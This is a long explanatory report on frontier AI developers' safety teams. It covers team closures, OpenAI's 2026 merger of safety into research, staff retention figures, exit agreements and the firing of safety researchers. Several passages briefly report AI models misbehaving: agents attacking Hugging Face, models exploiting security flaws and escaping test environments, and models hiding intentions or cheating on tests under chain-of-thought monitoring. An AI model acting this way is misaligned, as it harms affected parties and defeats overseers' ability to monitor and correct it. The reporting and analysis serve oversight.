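But part of that difference may come from which teams outsiders know about. All of OpenAI's teams in the calculation date from 2023 or later, when reporters were following the company closely. If Google had started a small ethics team in 2018 and closed it after six months, it might have left no public trace. Leaving out such teams would make older companies' teams seem to last longer than they did.

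News coverage also creates a bias in the other direction. Reporters have a story when a safety team closes but not when it keeps operating, so teams that have quietly lasted for years are easy to leave out. This makes safety teams in general look more fragile than they are. Nobody can say which bias is larger without a full list of the teams each company has founded.

The closures weren't independent either. Twitter and Microsoft closed their teams within five months of each other, when technology companies were making large layoffs. OpenAI's closures all happened under the same chief executive. The twelve teams therefore provide less information than twelve unrelated cases would, so the confidence interval is too narrow.

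### How long other teams last

AI companies reorganise often, so a safety team's short life doesn't necessarily mean the company cares less about safety. Meta created a division for AGI research in May 2025 and had dissolved it by late August, when it reorganised its new Superintelligence Labs into four groups, according to The Decoder's *Meta's superintelligence hires left for OpenAI after only a few weeks* (2025). The division lasted about three months even though it was working on one of Mark Zuckerberg's highest priorities.

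OpenAI has closed product and research teams just as quickly. It launched its Sora video app in September 2025 and shut it down about six months later, citing a lack of compute. Tokenfeed, a news aggregator, reports that OpenAI then split up OpenAI for Science and moved the group's tool for researchers, along with the tool's staff, to the coding product Codex. The group had lasted about seven months. OpenAI also closed its first robotics team around 2020 and dismantled a second in 2026.

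Meta's AGI division, Sora and OpenAI for Science each lasted less time than Superalignment, the shortest-lived safety team in the calculation, which is a reason not to treat every closed safety team as proof of hostility to safety. These examples can't support a fair comparison of closure rates, though, because they are all teams that closed. Including ChatGPT and Codex, which survived, would raise the survival rate for OpenAI's non-safety teams.

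A fair test of whether safety teams close more often than others would be to list every team OpenAI had in, say, January 2024 and count how many of each kind still existed in January 2026. Suppose it had 40 teams, four of them for safety (these numbers are invented). If two of the safety teams and 18 of the other 36 had closed, both rates would be 50%, so safety teams would have closed no more often than the rest. If only nine of the others had closed, safety teams would have closed at twice the rate of the rest. OpenAI could easily do this count, but outsiders can't.

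Even if companies close safety teams at the same rate as other teams, the effects may be harder for the public to see. Users lost an app when OpenAI closed Sora and could try a competitor's, but the public may not find out which checks have stopped when a company closes a team that looks for catastrophic risks. A company that reorganises often therefore needs a clear record of who takes over each safety function, including those whose loss customers wouldn't notice.

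### The July 2026 merger

OpenAI kept its safety teams when it merged safety and research, but the merger changed who was in charge. Johannes Heidecke, the head of safety systems, told staff the same week that he was leaving. Saachi Jain replaced him as interim head under Mia Glaese, who had been head of alignment and took responsibility for both research and safety.

Chief research officer Mark Chen explained the change in his memo, which Zeff reported for Wired. Chen wrote that OpenAI was training models "at a much faster cadence" and that release cycles had become much shorter, which had created bigger coordination problems for safety than ever before.

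Embedding safety researchers in the team that trains a model may let them catch problems early enough to fix the cause. If OpenAI trains a model for three months and gives the safety team two weeks with the finished version, the team can find a fault but may be too late to fix its cause. A researcher who follows training from the start might notice in the second week that the model is learning to cheat on tests, and persuade engineers to change the rewards. The company would then get a safer model without delaying its release.

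However, Chen's explanation takes the faster schedule as given. OpenAI could also have solved the coordination problem by releasing models less often.

The merger was perhaps a smaller change than it seemed. *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits* (Stan, 2026) reports that it was the second time in under two years that OpenAI had put safety under a research leader, so the safety organisation was not fully independent before July. Glaese had also led alignment work herself, so the research side had safety experience too.

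The change nevertheless came at a bad time. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face within days of Chen's memo, and OpenAI reportedly broke up Preparedness later the same month. In August, Axios' *OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh* (2026) cited a Wired report that the teams responsible for aligning OpenAI's most powerful models were going through a "messy reorganization". While staff are working out who they report to, they have less time to follow up a strange result, even if the new structure will eventually be better.

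### Who can refuse a release

Critics of the merger worry more about who can overrule safety staff than about which part of the company those staff work in. Jain reports to Glaese, and *The Safety Function Gets a New Boss*, a commentary on the change, points out that Glaese reports to Chen. An objection from Jain therefore has to get past two executives who are also responsible for producing new models. Either could take it seriously, but each has a reason to prefer a solution that keeps the launch on schedule.

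Dividing Preparedness by subject also leaves no single team with the whole picture, according to The Next Web. Suppose one group finds a model fairly good at breaking into computers, and another finds it fairly good at planning laboratory work. Each result falls below that group's threshold for danger. A model that can both steal a laboratory's private data and understand it may be much more dangerous than either result suggests, but neither group is responsible for testing the combination.

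OpenAI responds that the leaders for each type of risk all report to Jain. That gives one person access to every group's results. The reporting structure does not show that she has staff to study how the risks combine, as a central team could, or that she can stop a release if she finds a problem.

The old structure also had a serious failure. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that, before OpenAI's models reached Hugging Face, the company missed or failed to act on several signs that they were exploiting security flaws and escaping from test environments. Those signs appeared while Preparedness still had its own head, and mostly before the merger, so having separate safety teams didn't guarantee that anyone would act on a warning. But the failure doesn't show that embedding would have worked better, because some of the people closest to the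 models missed the signs too.

Microsoft's experience also complicates the choice between embedded and separate teams. Its Ethics and Society team worked with product designers, while its Office of Responsible AI wrote rules centrally. Former members of Ethics and Society said that designers often didn't know how to apply the rules to a product and needed the team's help. Microsoft closed Ethics and Society and kept the central office, the reverse of what OpenAI says it is doing. A company can formally do without either kind of team and still describe its safety work as integrated.

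Google moved its responsibility team away from the researchers and towards the people who deal with governments, the opposite of OpenAI's move. Google employees also worried about the team's independence. A research executive may want to release a model on time, and a lobbyist may want to avoid a finding that would encourage regulation, so moving a team away from research protects its independence only if its new boss has less reason to overrule it.

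### What would settle the argument

Supporters and critics of embedding make different predictions, and a company's internal records could test them. At a hypothetical company, safety staff made 20 serious objections to launches in the year before a merger, managers delayed 8 launches as a result, and users found 10 serious faults after release. The table shows three possible results for the following year, again with invented numbers and assuming the company releases the same number of models.

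| Serious objections | Launches delayed | Serious faults after release | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 4 | 4 | Embedded staff fix more problems before they become reasons to delay |
| 20 | 2 | 14 | Staff still object, but managers overrule them more often |
| 5 | 2 | 14 | Staff notice fewer problems or have stopped objecting |

In the first and last rows, managers accept 40% of objections, the same share as before the merger, even though one company has become safer and the other more dangerous. The number of delayed launches is also ambiguous, because good early work and weak safety staff can both reduce it. An evaluator would need to know what staff objected to, how managers responded and what went wrong later. It would also help to know the time between a first warning and a repair, since embedding ought to shorten it.

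The last row could apply to OpenAI. In October it fired three safety researchers, who said its statements about their dismissals had discouraged colleagues from disagreeing openly, according to the Associated Press article *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). OpenAI says it fired them for mishandling sensitive information, not for raising safety concerns. If staff became more cautious about objecting, whatever the reason for the firings, a fall in recorded objections after October would be poor evidence that embedding was working.

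The Next Web suggested that outsiders watch whether OpenAI announces its next pause or somebody else discovers it. OpenAI disclosed its September training pause itself, but the public learned from The Wall Street Journal that it had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra. Both decisions show that someone at OpenAI could still stop work on a model after the merger. OpenAI hasn't said whether safety staff could have stopped either model if research leaders had wanted to continue.

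## How long safety staff stay

No frontier developer publishes figures on how long its safety staff stay. Outsiders rely on retention figures for whole companies, one former employee's estimate for OpenAI, and news coverage of a few senior people's careers.

### Company-wide retention

The most quoted figures come from SignalFire (2025), a venture capital firm that tracks careers through public LinkedIn profiles. It took the people each company had hired at least two years earlier and calculated what share had stayed to the end of their second year. The last column below converts that share into a yearly loss, assuming that people leave at a steady rate:

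yearly loss = 1 − √(share who stayed two years)

| Company | Stayed two years | Equivalent yearly loss |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 80% | 10.6% |
| Google DeepMind | 78% | 11.7% |
| OpenAI | 67% | 18.1% |
| Meta (whole company) | 64% | 20.0% |

The Anthropic figure covers people hired between 2021 and early 2023, according to TechRepublic's *Highest Staff Retention Rate of AI Giants is This Startup*. These were some of the company's first employees, few of whom joined after ChatGPT set off the competition for AI researchers. Fortune (2025) described the figure as the retention rate for everyone hired over the last two years. That measure would make retention look better, because the most recent hires have had little time to leave.

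Meta's figure is the hardest to interpret. It includes people with no AI role, and Meta laid off about 21,000 employees between late 2022 and spring 2023, when many of these hires were new. LinkedIn profiles may be out of date, and they show that someone left but not whether they wanted to.

SignalFire doesn't publish how many people each percentage is based on. If Anthropic's group had 150 members (an invented figure), the margin of error would give a range of about 74% to 86%, and its two-point lead over DeepMind could easily be due to chance. OpenAI's gap is more likely to be real.

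The ranking also depends on the measure. Semafor's *Meta has best hiring, retention rates among Big Tech, study shows* (2025) reports that in August 2025 SignalFire called Meta "Best in Show" because two engineers had joined it for each one who left. Meta had come last in SignalFire's retention table three months earlier. A company can have a good ratio of hires to leavers just by hiring quickly. SignalFire invests in start-ups and advertises its database to them, so it benefits from publicity for such findings.

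The next edition of SignalFire's report (2026) gives no new retention figures for AI developers, but it puts yearly attrition at 12 large technology companies at about 9% for engineers and 13% for sales and design staff. By that standard, Anthropic's early losses look ordinary and OpenAI's look high. But large, older companies employ many long-serving people, who tend to leave less often than newcomers.

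Newer figures come from Zeki Data, a British company that tracks 20,900 people in research and advanced engineering jobs at ten companies. *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent* (Nolan, 2026) reports that in 2025 Anthropic hired 22 of these people for each one who left, OpenAI 5.7 and Meta 3. Google DeepMind's ratio of hires to departures fell from about 12 in the second quarter of 2023 to about 2 in the third quarter of 2026.

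Combining these ratios with growth rates gives a rough rate of leaving:

leavers = net growth in staff / (hires per leaver − 1)

Zeki estimates that OpenAI's staff in these jobs grew by about 97% a year. If OpenAI started a year with 1,000 such people, it would end with 1,970. Dividing the increase of 970 by 4.7 gives about 206 leavers, or 14% of the average number employed during the year. The same calculation for Anthropic, which grew by 152% a year, gives about 4%. These estimates are loose because the growth rates are averages since 2022, while the ratios are for 2025. Many of the people they cover had also only recently joined.

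Neither SignalFire nor Zeki gives separate figures for safety staff. Zeki also excludes managers, so its figures leave out the heads of safety teams.

### Kokotajlo's estimate

The best-known estimate of departures among safety staff comes from Daniel Kokotajlo, who worked at OpenAI from 2022 until April 2024. *Exodus at OpenAI* (Goldman, 2024) reported his estimate that the number of people there working on the safety of future, highly capable AI had fallen from about 30 to about 16 by August 2024. Most of the drop happened within a few months.

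Public records support the figure of about 14 departures. Goldman named eight people who had left, in addition to Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, the heads of Superalignment. Fortune (2024) had already reported the departures of Kokotajlo, William Saunders and Leopold Aschenbrenner, who was reportedly fired by OpenAI for leaking information. If all 13 belonged to the original 30, they account for nearly all of the departures.

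An OpenAI spokesperson replied that the company was proud of its record of providing "the most capable and safest AI systems," believed in its scientific approach to risk, and agreed that rigorous debate about the risks was crucial. The spokesperson did not give a different count.

Kokotajlo, a critic of OpenAI who had left four months earlier, thought people were "individually giving up" as the company concentrated on products, though he said he couldn't speak for all of them. He acknowledged that some of those who remained had moved to teams where they could do similar work.

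Even so, 14 departures from a group of 30 is far above normal turnover. At OpenAI's company-wide rate of about 18% a year, a group that size would lose about four people in eight months. By Zeki's count, 13 of the 29 people who wrote Google DeepMind's 2021 AlphaFold2 paper have left the company, almost the same share, but over five years.

The departures weren't independent, since a researcher may well leave after a manager does. Kokotajlo also made his count just after a crisis, so it can't represent OpenAI's turnover in other years. The company grew from about 770 employees in November 2023 to about 1,700 a year later. If his numbers are right, the group shrank from roughly 4% of the staff to 1%.

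### The heads of safety at OpenAI

OpenAI has divided responsibility for safety among several people at a time. This table includes Aleksander Madry because he was the first head of Preparedness.

| Person | Role | Dates in the role | Time in the role | Next step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jan Leike | Joint head of Superalignment | July 2023 to May 2024 | 10 months | Anthropic |
| Lilian Weng | Head of safety systems, then vice-president of research and safety | 2023 to November 2024 | Between one and two years | Thinking Machines, a start-up |
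| Aleksander Madry | Head of Preparedness | October 2023 to July 2024 | 9 months | Research on AI reasoning at OpenAI |
| Joaquin Quiñonero Candela | Head of Preparedness | July 2024 to March 2025 | 8 months | Healthcare work at OpenAI |
| Johannes Heidecke | Head of safety systems | 2024 to July 2026 | About two years | Left OpenAI |
| Dylan Scandinaro | Head of Preparedness | February to July 2026 | 5 months | Work on self-improving AI at OpenAI |
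| Saachi Jain | Interim head of safety systems | From July 2026 | About 5 months, if still in post in December | |

The full length of Jain's time in the role is not yet known. She began as interim head while OpenAI looked for a permanent one, but by August a spokesperson was calling her "our head of safety", according to The Next Web.

None of the three heads of Preparedness held the job for a year. Together they held it for about 22 of the 33 months from the team's founding to its disputed closure. The heads of safety systems held their jobs longer.

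Most of these people worked at OpenAI for much longer than they held the roles they are known for. Weng worked there for almost seven years and Leike for more than three. Stan reports that Heidecke joined in 2021 as an AI safety analyst, so he spent five years at the company. The three heads of Preparedness all stayed at OpenAI when they gave up the post, although Madry later left and came back. A list of resignations from OpenAI would therefore omit half of the six completed terms in the table.

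Some of this movement was deliberate. In April 2025 an OpenAI spokesperson told Obsolete that the Safety Advisory Group, the staff committee that oversees safety decisions, rotated its leadership every year to balance continuity with "fresh and timely perspectives". Rotation makes a company less dependent on one person, but it can also reduce a safety team's influence, because each new head has to earn executives' trust. A former senior employee told Obsolete that Madry had at one point been the only person in a safety role with any real power.

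Such lists are less reliable than they look because sources disagree about job titles. Mint says David Robinson, who left in September 2026, led the Safety Systems team from 2024, but Stan lists Heidecke in that post. Tom's Hardware's *Former OpenAI safety employee says company’s safety culture is broken* calls Robinson the safety transparency lead, which fits his work on safety reports better. He isn't in the table, but CNA's *OpenAI safety employee quits, says 'time for trial and error is over'* reports that he stayed for three and a half years and oversaw the safety reports for 12 model launches.

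### Anthropic for comparison

Anthropic's frontier safety policy makes one executive, the Responsible Scaling Officer, responsible for ensuring that the company follows it. Sam McCandlish held the post from September 2023 until October 2024, when Jared Kaplan took over. If Kaplan still held it in December 2026, he had done so for more than two years, longer than anyone in OpenAI's table. Leike began working on alignment at Anthropic in May 2024, so if he was still there in December 2026, he had stayed for more than two and a half years.

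McCandlish and Kaplan are co-founders with large stakes in Anthropic and a share in controlling it, so they have far more reason to stay than a manager hired from outside. Mrinank Sharma, who wasn't a founder, led Anthropic's safeguards research team for about a year before leaving in February 2026. Scandinaro worked at Anthropic for nine months before OpenAI hired him. Anthropic seems to have had steadier leadership at the top, but these few careers don't show that its hired safety managers stay longer than OpenAI's.

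### What keeps people and what draws them away

OpenAI advertised the Preparedness job with base pay of up to $555,000 a year, plus equity (Tang, 2026, *OpenAI fills safety job listed at $555,000 with hire from rival Anthropic*). Few nonprofits or governments can match that pay, but rival developers can. In the summer of 2025, Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, made personal offers to researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Anthropic's Dario Amodei refused to match them because he thought it would be unfair to equally talented engineers whom Meta hadn't approached. According to OODA Loop, he said his employees were staying anyway.

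Equity can matter more than salary. Companies usually grant shares that vest, meaning employees come to own them gradually, often over four years. Suppose a researcher receives 40,000 shares worth $25 each. After two years she owns half of them and the price has risen to $80. If she leaves, she gives up the other 20,000, worth $1.6 million, or $800,000 for each of the two remaining years. A rival company can make up for that loss with its own shares, which a nonprofit doesn't have.

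The same growth attracts people to companies that haven't yet listed. Current and former DeepMind employees told Nolan that the chance to own shares in OpenAI or Anthropic before they list was one reason for the recent departures. Google is already public and worth trillions, so its shares are less likely to bring a huge gain.

After a listing, vested shares give employees less reason to stay, because they can sell them and afford to take lower-paid work. Companies usually make staff wait up to six months after a listing before selling. If Anthropic does the same, some of its employees will first be able to sell around May 2027. Bernstein found that inventors leave newly listed companies more often, which suggests that departures could rise then. The effect may be more gradual at OpenAI because it has let employees sell shares privately, including $6.6 billion worth in October 2025.

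Contracts can also make it harder for safety staff to leave, depending on where they work. Business Insider reported in April 2025 that Google DeepMind had used noncompete agreements to bar some staff in Britain from joining a rival for up to a year. California, where OpenAI and Anthropic have their headquarters, doesn't enforce such agreements against ordinary employees.

Access to the newest models and the compute to study them gives safety researchers another reason to stay. Someone at a nonprofit can examine open models but can't easily watch a frontier model during training or argue about its release. The freedom to publish elsewhere is a reason to leave. Zeki's researchers think that DeepMind's tighter publication rules may have made it less attractive to scientists, although several other changes happened at the same time.

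People worried about AI may stay because they hope to make the company safer, or leave because they have lost that hope. Robinson said he should have stayed to push for a change in OpenAI's thinking, but found that the pace of work made this nearly impossible. Kokotajlo told Goldman that he had probably made a positive difference at OpenAI and didn't regret joining, but did regret not leaving earlier.

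Pay and conviction can also affect which staff stay. Kokotajlo warned that colleagues' opinions and financial incentives shape which views seem reasonable inside a company. If the most worried staff leave first and the company replaces them with people who are more comfortable with its plans, the team may stay the same size but object less often.

### Where leavers go

Many people who leave one developer join another. Zeki found that 25% of the researchers and engineers who left DeepMind in the year to August 2026 went to Anthropic, 21% to Meta and 14% to OpenAI. At least 60% therefore moved to another frontier developer, though the figures don't show how many worked on safety before or after the move.

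Safety researchers have followed similar routes. Leike, Jan Hendrik Kirchner and Todor Markov all went from OpenAI to Anthropic. So did John Schulman, who left about six months later for Thinking Machines, where Weng also went. Scandinaro worked at Google DeepMind from 2022, moved to Anthropic in May 2025 and joined OpenAI in February 2026, according to Mint's *'Things to move fast'*. He worked for three frontier developers in less than a year, but the field of AI safety arguably gained him, since at DeepMind he had been a product manager working on training data for its Gemini models.

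SignalFire found that engineers were eight times more likely to leave OpenAI for Anthropic than to move the other way, and nearly 11 times more likely to leave DeepMind for Anthropic than the reverse. It cautioned that some of the movement from DeepMind was to be expected because DeepMind's staff was larger and had been there longer.

Others leave the frontier developers altogether:

- **Start-ups:** Sutskever founded Safe Superintelligence, which aims to build a safe AI more capable than people.
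- **Nonprofits:** Kokotajlo founded the AI Futures Project, which forecasts how AI will develop. Miles Brundage, OpenAI's former adviser on AGI readiness, founded an institute that promotes independent auditing of AI companies.
- **Government:** Paul Christiano, who had led alignment research at OpenAI, became head of safety at the US AI Safety Institute in 2024. Geoffrey Irving, another former OpenAI researcher, became chief scientist at its British counterpart, a post he has since left, according to The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits*.
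- **Other work:** Aschenbrenner started an investment fund. Candela left safety for healthcare without leaving OpenAI.

Retention in the field looks much better if people count as lost only when they stop doing safety work, rather than whenever they resign. Christiano and Irving, for example, may have had more influence over several companies from a government institute than they would have had over one company as employees.

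But a move between developers can still do harm. Suppose two developers each have 20 alignment researchers and ten move from the first to the second. The field still has 40, but the first developer has only ten left to study its own models, which may be as widely used as before. Published research can make up for part of the loss, but it doesn't replace someone who knows how a particular model was trained and can object when its tests go wrong. Noncompete agreements add to the harm, because a researcher who has to wait a year before joining a rival's safety team does no work for either company in the meantime.

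### What ten departures mean

A news report that ten people have left a safety team means little without the team's size. Two teams could each start the year with 30 people and lose ten, with staff leaving and arriving at a steady pace.

| | Team that hires nobody | Team that grows |
|---|---|---|
| People at the start | 30 | 30 |
| Departures | 10 | 10 |
| Hires | 0 | 130 |
| People at the end | 20 | 150 |
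| Average size | 25 | 90 |
| Departures as a share of average size | 40% | 11% |

The growing team's turnover rate is close to that of engineers at large technology companies. But if all ten people who left were among its original 30 members, it has lost a third of its most experienced people, the same share as the other team. If they were all new hires, it has kept everyone it started with. Kokotajlo's figure resembles a count of the original members, while a company would probably prefer to publish the 11%, and both figures can be accurate.

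Lists of prominent departures have the same problem. Mint names ten senior people besides Robinson who left OpenAI in 2026. Three of them, Heidecke, Chloé Bakalar and Joshua Achiam, had worked on safety, ethics or the company's mission. The other seven worked on sales, operations, marketing, robotics, business software or research. Without knowing how many senior people OpenAI employed in each group, readers can't tell which group was leaving faster.

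### Measuring turnover properly

A company could calculate a real turnover rate from its personnel records. It would need the date each person started and stopped doing safety work, their seniority and hiring date, and whether they resigned, lost their job or moved to another team. It would need the same information for colleagues outside safety. It could then divide departures by person-years, the total time that everyone in the group worked:

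turnover rate = departures / person-years

Suppose a hypothetical company lost 12 safety staff over 80 person-years of work and 150 other staff over 1,500. The rates are 15 and 10 departures per 100 person-years, so safety staff appear to leave at a 50% higher rate. The gap could shrink if the company compared people with similar seniority and tenure, since newer employees tend to leave more often.

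Even perfect records might not quickly show whether safety staff leave at a different rate from other staff. With only 12 departures, the 95% confidence interval for the safety staff's departure rate runs from about 8 to 26 per 100, so the true rate could easily be the same as everyone else's. Researchers would need several years of data from a team of 80, or pooled records from several companies that use the same definitions. Embedded evaluators could collect these records without publishing anyone's name.

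In the meantime, outsiders could study safety papers the way Zeki studied AlphaFold. They could find out where everyone who signed a developer's safety papers in, say, 2023 works now, and compare them with those who signed its other papers that year. This method would miss staff who don't publish, including many who build filters or test models before release. It would also count people as retained if they stayed at the company but stopped working on safety, as Candela did.

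## What happens to safety staff who object

A safety researcher who has given up objecting counts the same in retention figures as one who objects every week. Staff may go quiet because managers ignore them, because company rules keep them from talking to outsiders, or because a colleague who spoke up lost her job.

### The choices and their costs

Suppose a researcher at a frontier developer finds that a new model can hide its intentions from the company's monitoring, and her manager wants to release it anyway. She can go to executives, a safety committee or the board. OpenAI also has an anonymous "integrity hotline", according to Axios' *OpenAI insiders' call* (2024). Raising the problem internally breaks no confidentiality rule and carries the least risk. But the people she tells may already have approved the release, and she may get a reputation for being difficult.

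A safety employee who objects can talk to an outside evaluator if the company has brought one in. The evaluator can check her claim and may be able to publish it. However, she has to judge what she is allowed to share, and the company can fire her if it thinks she shared too much.

A safety employee who goes public puts more pressure on the company, but she will probably break a confidentiality agreement if she gives details. She could try to publish her findings as research, but that usually needs the company's approval. Miles Brundage, OpenAI's former adviser on AGI readiness, said when he left in 2024 that the company had put increasingly tight limits on what he could publish, Fortune reported. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI governance researcher, told Fortune that the company's communications and lobbying staff had gained influence over deciding which research on AGI risks was fit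 to publish.

A safety employee who objects can also resign. She would then be freer to criticise the company, though she would still have to keep its secrets. She would lose her unvested shares, her access to the models and her chance to object to the next release. An employee who left OpenAI before May 2024 might also have lost her vested shares.

### OpenAI's exit agreements

In May 2024 Kelsey Piper reported in Vox that OpenAI asked departing employees to sign an agreement never to criticise the company, and to keep the agreement itself secret. Anyone who refused risked losing their vested equity, which for many was most of what they owned. Kokotajlo refused, and Transformer's *OpenAI is haemorrhaging safety talent* reports that he gave up his equity to stay free to criticise the company. The New York Times valued the equity at about $1.7 million.

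Altman replied that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity, that he hadn't known about the provision and that he was embarrassed by it. Vox then published company documents with his signature that gave OpenAI the power to take back vested equity. Within days, OpenAI told former employees that it would not cancel theirs and released them from their promise not to criticise the company, except where it had made the same promise to them.

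Altman's claim that OpenAI never used the power is weak reassurance, because OpenAI would have had no need to use it if the threat persuaded everyone to sign. OpenAI also had leverage through its control over who could take part in company-arranged share sales, since shares in a private company are hard to sell any other way. CNBC reported in June 2024 that OpenAI had changed its rules for these sales to treat current and former employees alike.

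### Leopold Aschenbrenner and the "right to warn"

In April 2024 OpenAI fired two safety researchers, Leopold Aschenbrenner and Pavel Izmailov, for allegedly leaking information, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI fires two AI safety researchers for alleged leaks*. Aschenbrenner said he had only shared a harmless brainstorming document with three outside researchers, as The Free Press Journal recalls in *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats*.

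Aschenbrenner had also sent OpenAI's board a memo about the company's security. He says OpenAI told him the memo was why he was fired rather than just warned. Mowshowitz wrote in *OpenAI #8* that he had seen no denial, but OpenAI issued one the following month, telling The New York Times that the concerns Aschenbrenner raised had not led to his departure. Since Aschenbrenner admits sharing the document, the main question is whether OpenAI would have fired someone who had shared it but never complained to the board.

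That June, eleven current and former OpenAI employees and two from Google DeepMind signed an open letter, "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence", which VentureBeat printed in full. They asked AI companies to:

- stop using agreements that forbid criticism over risks, and stop threatening critics' vested equity
- give staff an anonymous way to reach the board, regulators and an independent expert organisation
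- let staff discuss risks publicly as long as they protect trade secrets
- not punish staff who reveal confidential information about risks after other channels have failed.

According to The Verge Today, the signatories argued that whistleblower laws mostly protect people who report illegal acts, while many of the risks that worried them were unregulated. Platformer's *What aren’t the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* criticized the signatories for giving few details of what the companies had done wrong. This is a fair criticism of the letter as evidence, but confidentiality agreements stopped them from giving many. Six of the eleven OpenAI signatories stayed anonymous, and the other five had already left the company.

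The last request was the most demanding, because it would let an employee decide when internal channels had failed. OpenAI pointed to its hotline and its board's safety committee, but both were inside the company, so neither helped an employee who thought the company was ignoring their concerns.

OpenAI fired Ryan Beiermeister, a senior safety executive, in early 2026 after she opposed its plan to allow sexual content in ChatGPT. Landymore reports in *OpenAI Fires Top Safety Exec Who Opposed ChatGPT’s “Adult Mode”* that the company accused her of sex discrimination against a male colleague, which she denies.

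### The dismissals of October 2026

On 1 October 2026, OpenAI fired two alignment researchers, Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni, and Jasmine Wang, a programme manager on the safety team. All three had worked on a 2025 paper about the "chain of thought", the notes that a reasoning model writes before it answers. If a model plans to cheat on a test, it may write that down, and a monitor can catch it. The paper urged companies to preserve this way of monitoring their models.

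Hindustan Times' *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, which reprints a Wall Street Journal investigation, gives the fullest account of what followed. In the summer of 2026, staff at several AI companies were discussing designs that would reason for longer but write down less of their reasoning. Ryan Greenblatt, then chief scientist at Redwood Research, wrote a proposal asking companies not to adopt them. By August, Balesni and others at OpenAI had written a similar one. Balesni says OpenAI authorised him to discuss it with Greenblatt, and that he removed company secrets before sharing it.

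At the same time, METR was investigating the Hugging Face attack. Mia Glaese, who runs research and safety, wanted to keep outside groups from seeing OpenAI's intellectual property, while Korbak argued inside the company that METR would get too little access. OpenAI made Korbak its technical contact for METR, and METR hired Greenblatt to help read the logs. The two talked on OpenAI's Slack and on Signal, an encrypted messaging app. Because Greenblatt was now both an official investigator and an outside campaigner on a subject close to OpenAI's trade secrets, people could easily have disagreed about which conversations the company had approved.

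On 1 September The Information reported that OpenAI's Astra model used a new technique that made it more powerful but showed less of its reasoning. OpenAI began looking for the source of the leak. Its security staff asked three employees to unlock their personal phones, told Balesni that they suspected Greenblatt, and found that some of the chats with him were set to disappear. A week later OpenAI called the three to separate 2 p.m. meetings and fired them.

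The three published a letter to OpenAI's safety committees on 8 October, and OpenAI answered the next day. The table sets out their positions as reported by KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026), Hindustan Times and The Indian Express (2026).

| Point | The researchers | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Reason for the dismissals | OpenAI told Korbak that it was how he communicated with METR, Balesni that he talked too much to outside safety groups, and Wang that she had opened an executive's email | They broke rules on sensitive information more than once, and not only in dealing with an outside evaluator |
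| Signal | Korbak calls disappearing messages a basic security practice | Signal was not approved, but it was not the only reason |
| Wang's email access | She had asked IT to remove it nearly a year earlier, opened one sensitive email by mistake and reported it | The access itself was not the problem |
| Leaks | They never shared confidential information outside the company | There was a "significant breach of trust" beyond what their letter covers |
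| Their views on safety | Balesni believes OpenAI fired them for putting safety first | Their views played no part |

Outsiders can confirm the dismissals and the public statements but not the alleged breaches. OpenAI told Forlini (2026), in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*, that it had found a pattern of misconduct, but gave no examples. The researchers say it gave them no written explanation either. Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, believes most outside commentators sided with the researchers, but accepts that OpenAI could have legal or practical reasons for keeping quiet even if the firings were justified. The disappearing messages make the dispute harder to settle, because they could have shown whether the researchers leaked secrets.

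The timing fits the researchers' account. About five weeks after METR published the findings of an embarrassing investigation, OpenAI fired two people who had worked on it, and all three researchers had recently criticised the pace or direction of AI development in public. But 394 OpenAI employees had signed the "Pacing the Frontier" petition, according to Korbak, Wang and Balesni in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, and most of them evidently kept their jobs. Korbak had posted that he was unhappy with much of what OpenAI did and very happy that he was allowed to say so. So voicing a concern didn't usually get someone fired on its own, though working closely with outsiders may have been riskier.

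OpenAI also had a real leak to investigate, and a design that makes a model more capable is very valuable to a competitor. The company might have found a breach and still punished it more harshly because the researchers were troublesome. To rule this out, OpenAI would have to show how it treated staff with no record of dissent who discussed similar work with outsiders on Signal. Balesni has considered a more innocent explanation, writing that part of him hoped it was "just a badly executed investigation mixed with paranoia and lack of sleep", according to The Hans India's *OpenAI fires three safety researchers over Signal chats*.

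### What changed afterwards

The three had asked OpenAI to keep its promise to embed outside evaluators, preserve its ability to monitor its models, and tell staff clearly how they could work with outside safety groups. They feared that OpenAI would use their dismissal as an excuse to drop METR, but on 16 November it signed agreements with METR and three other organisations, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire (ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*).

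The terms make it hard for staff to use these evaluators as a confidential channel. If an employee who isn't on a pre-approved list contacts Apollo's team, Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation, according to Head Topics' *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Apollo also cannot publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may report the refusal (Mowshowitz, *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*).

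OpenAI told NPR that no standards exist yet for embedded evaluations, and that assessors can ask to speak to people who aren't on the list. That works if the assessor knows whom to ask for, but it doesn't help the researcher in the earlier example. Nobody outside her team knows about her worry, and she doesn't want her managers to learn that she has shared it.

Anthropic's agreement with METR gives staff a clearer rule about what they can share. Anthropic told employees they should share information with METR, except in certain categories such as model architectures. But Balesni was worried about model architecture, so an employee with the same concern would still have trouble explaining it to METR.

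Korbak says former colleagues have told him that they are now afraid to talk to outside groups or raise concerns. Nobody has measured how common this is. Mowshowitz noticed that OpenAI's staff made no public comment on the dismissals. They may have been afraid, agreed with the company, or known too little to take sides.

### Resigning in public

The best-known explanation for a resignation is Jan Leike's, from when he left OpenAI in May 2024. He wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products" and that he had disagreed with the company's leaders about its priorities for some time before reaching a breaking point. Staff have also resigned publicly from Anthropic, which Leike joined next. Mrinank Sharma, who led safeguards research there, left in February 2026 and warned in a letter that "the world is in peril".

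David Robinson left OpenAI in September 2026, and his reasons became clear only gradually. A month earlier, he had posted that the company was changing by the day, "but I do not know whether we are changing fast enough". Mint at first reported that the exact reason for his departure was unclear, but he later said that the time for trial and error was over.

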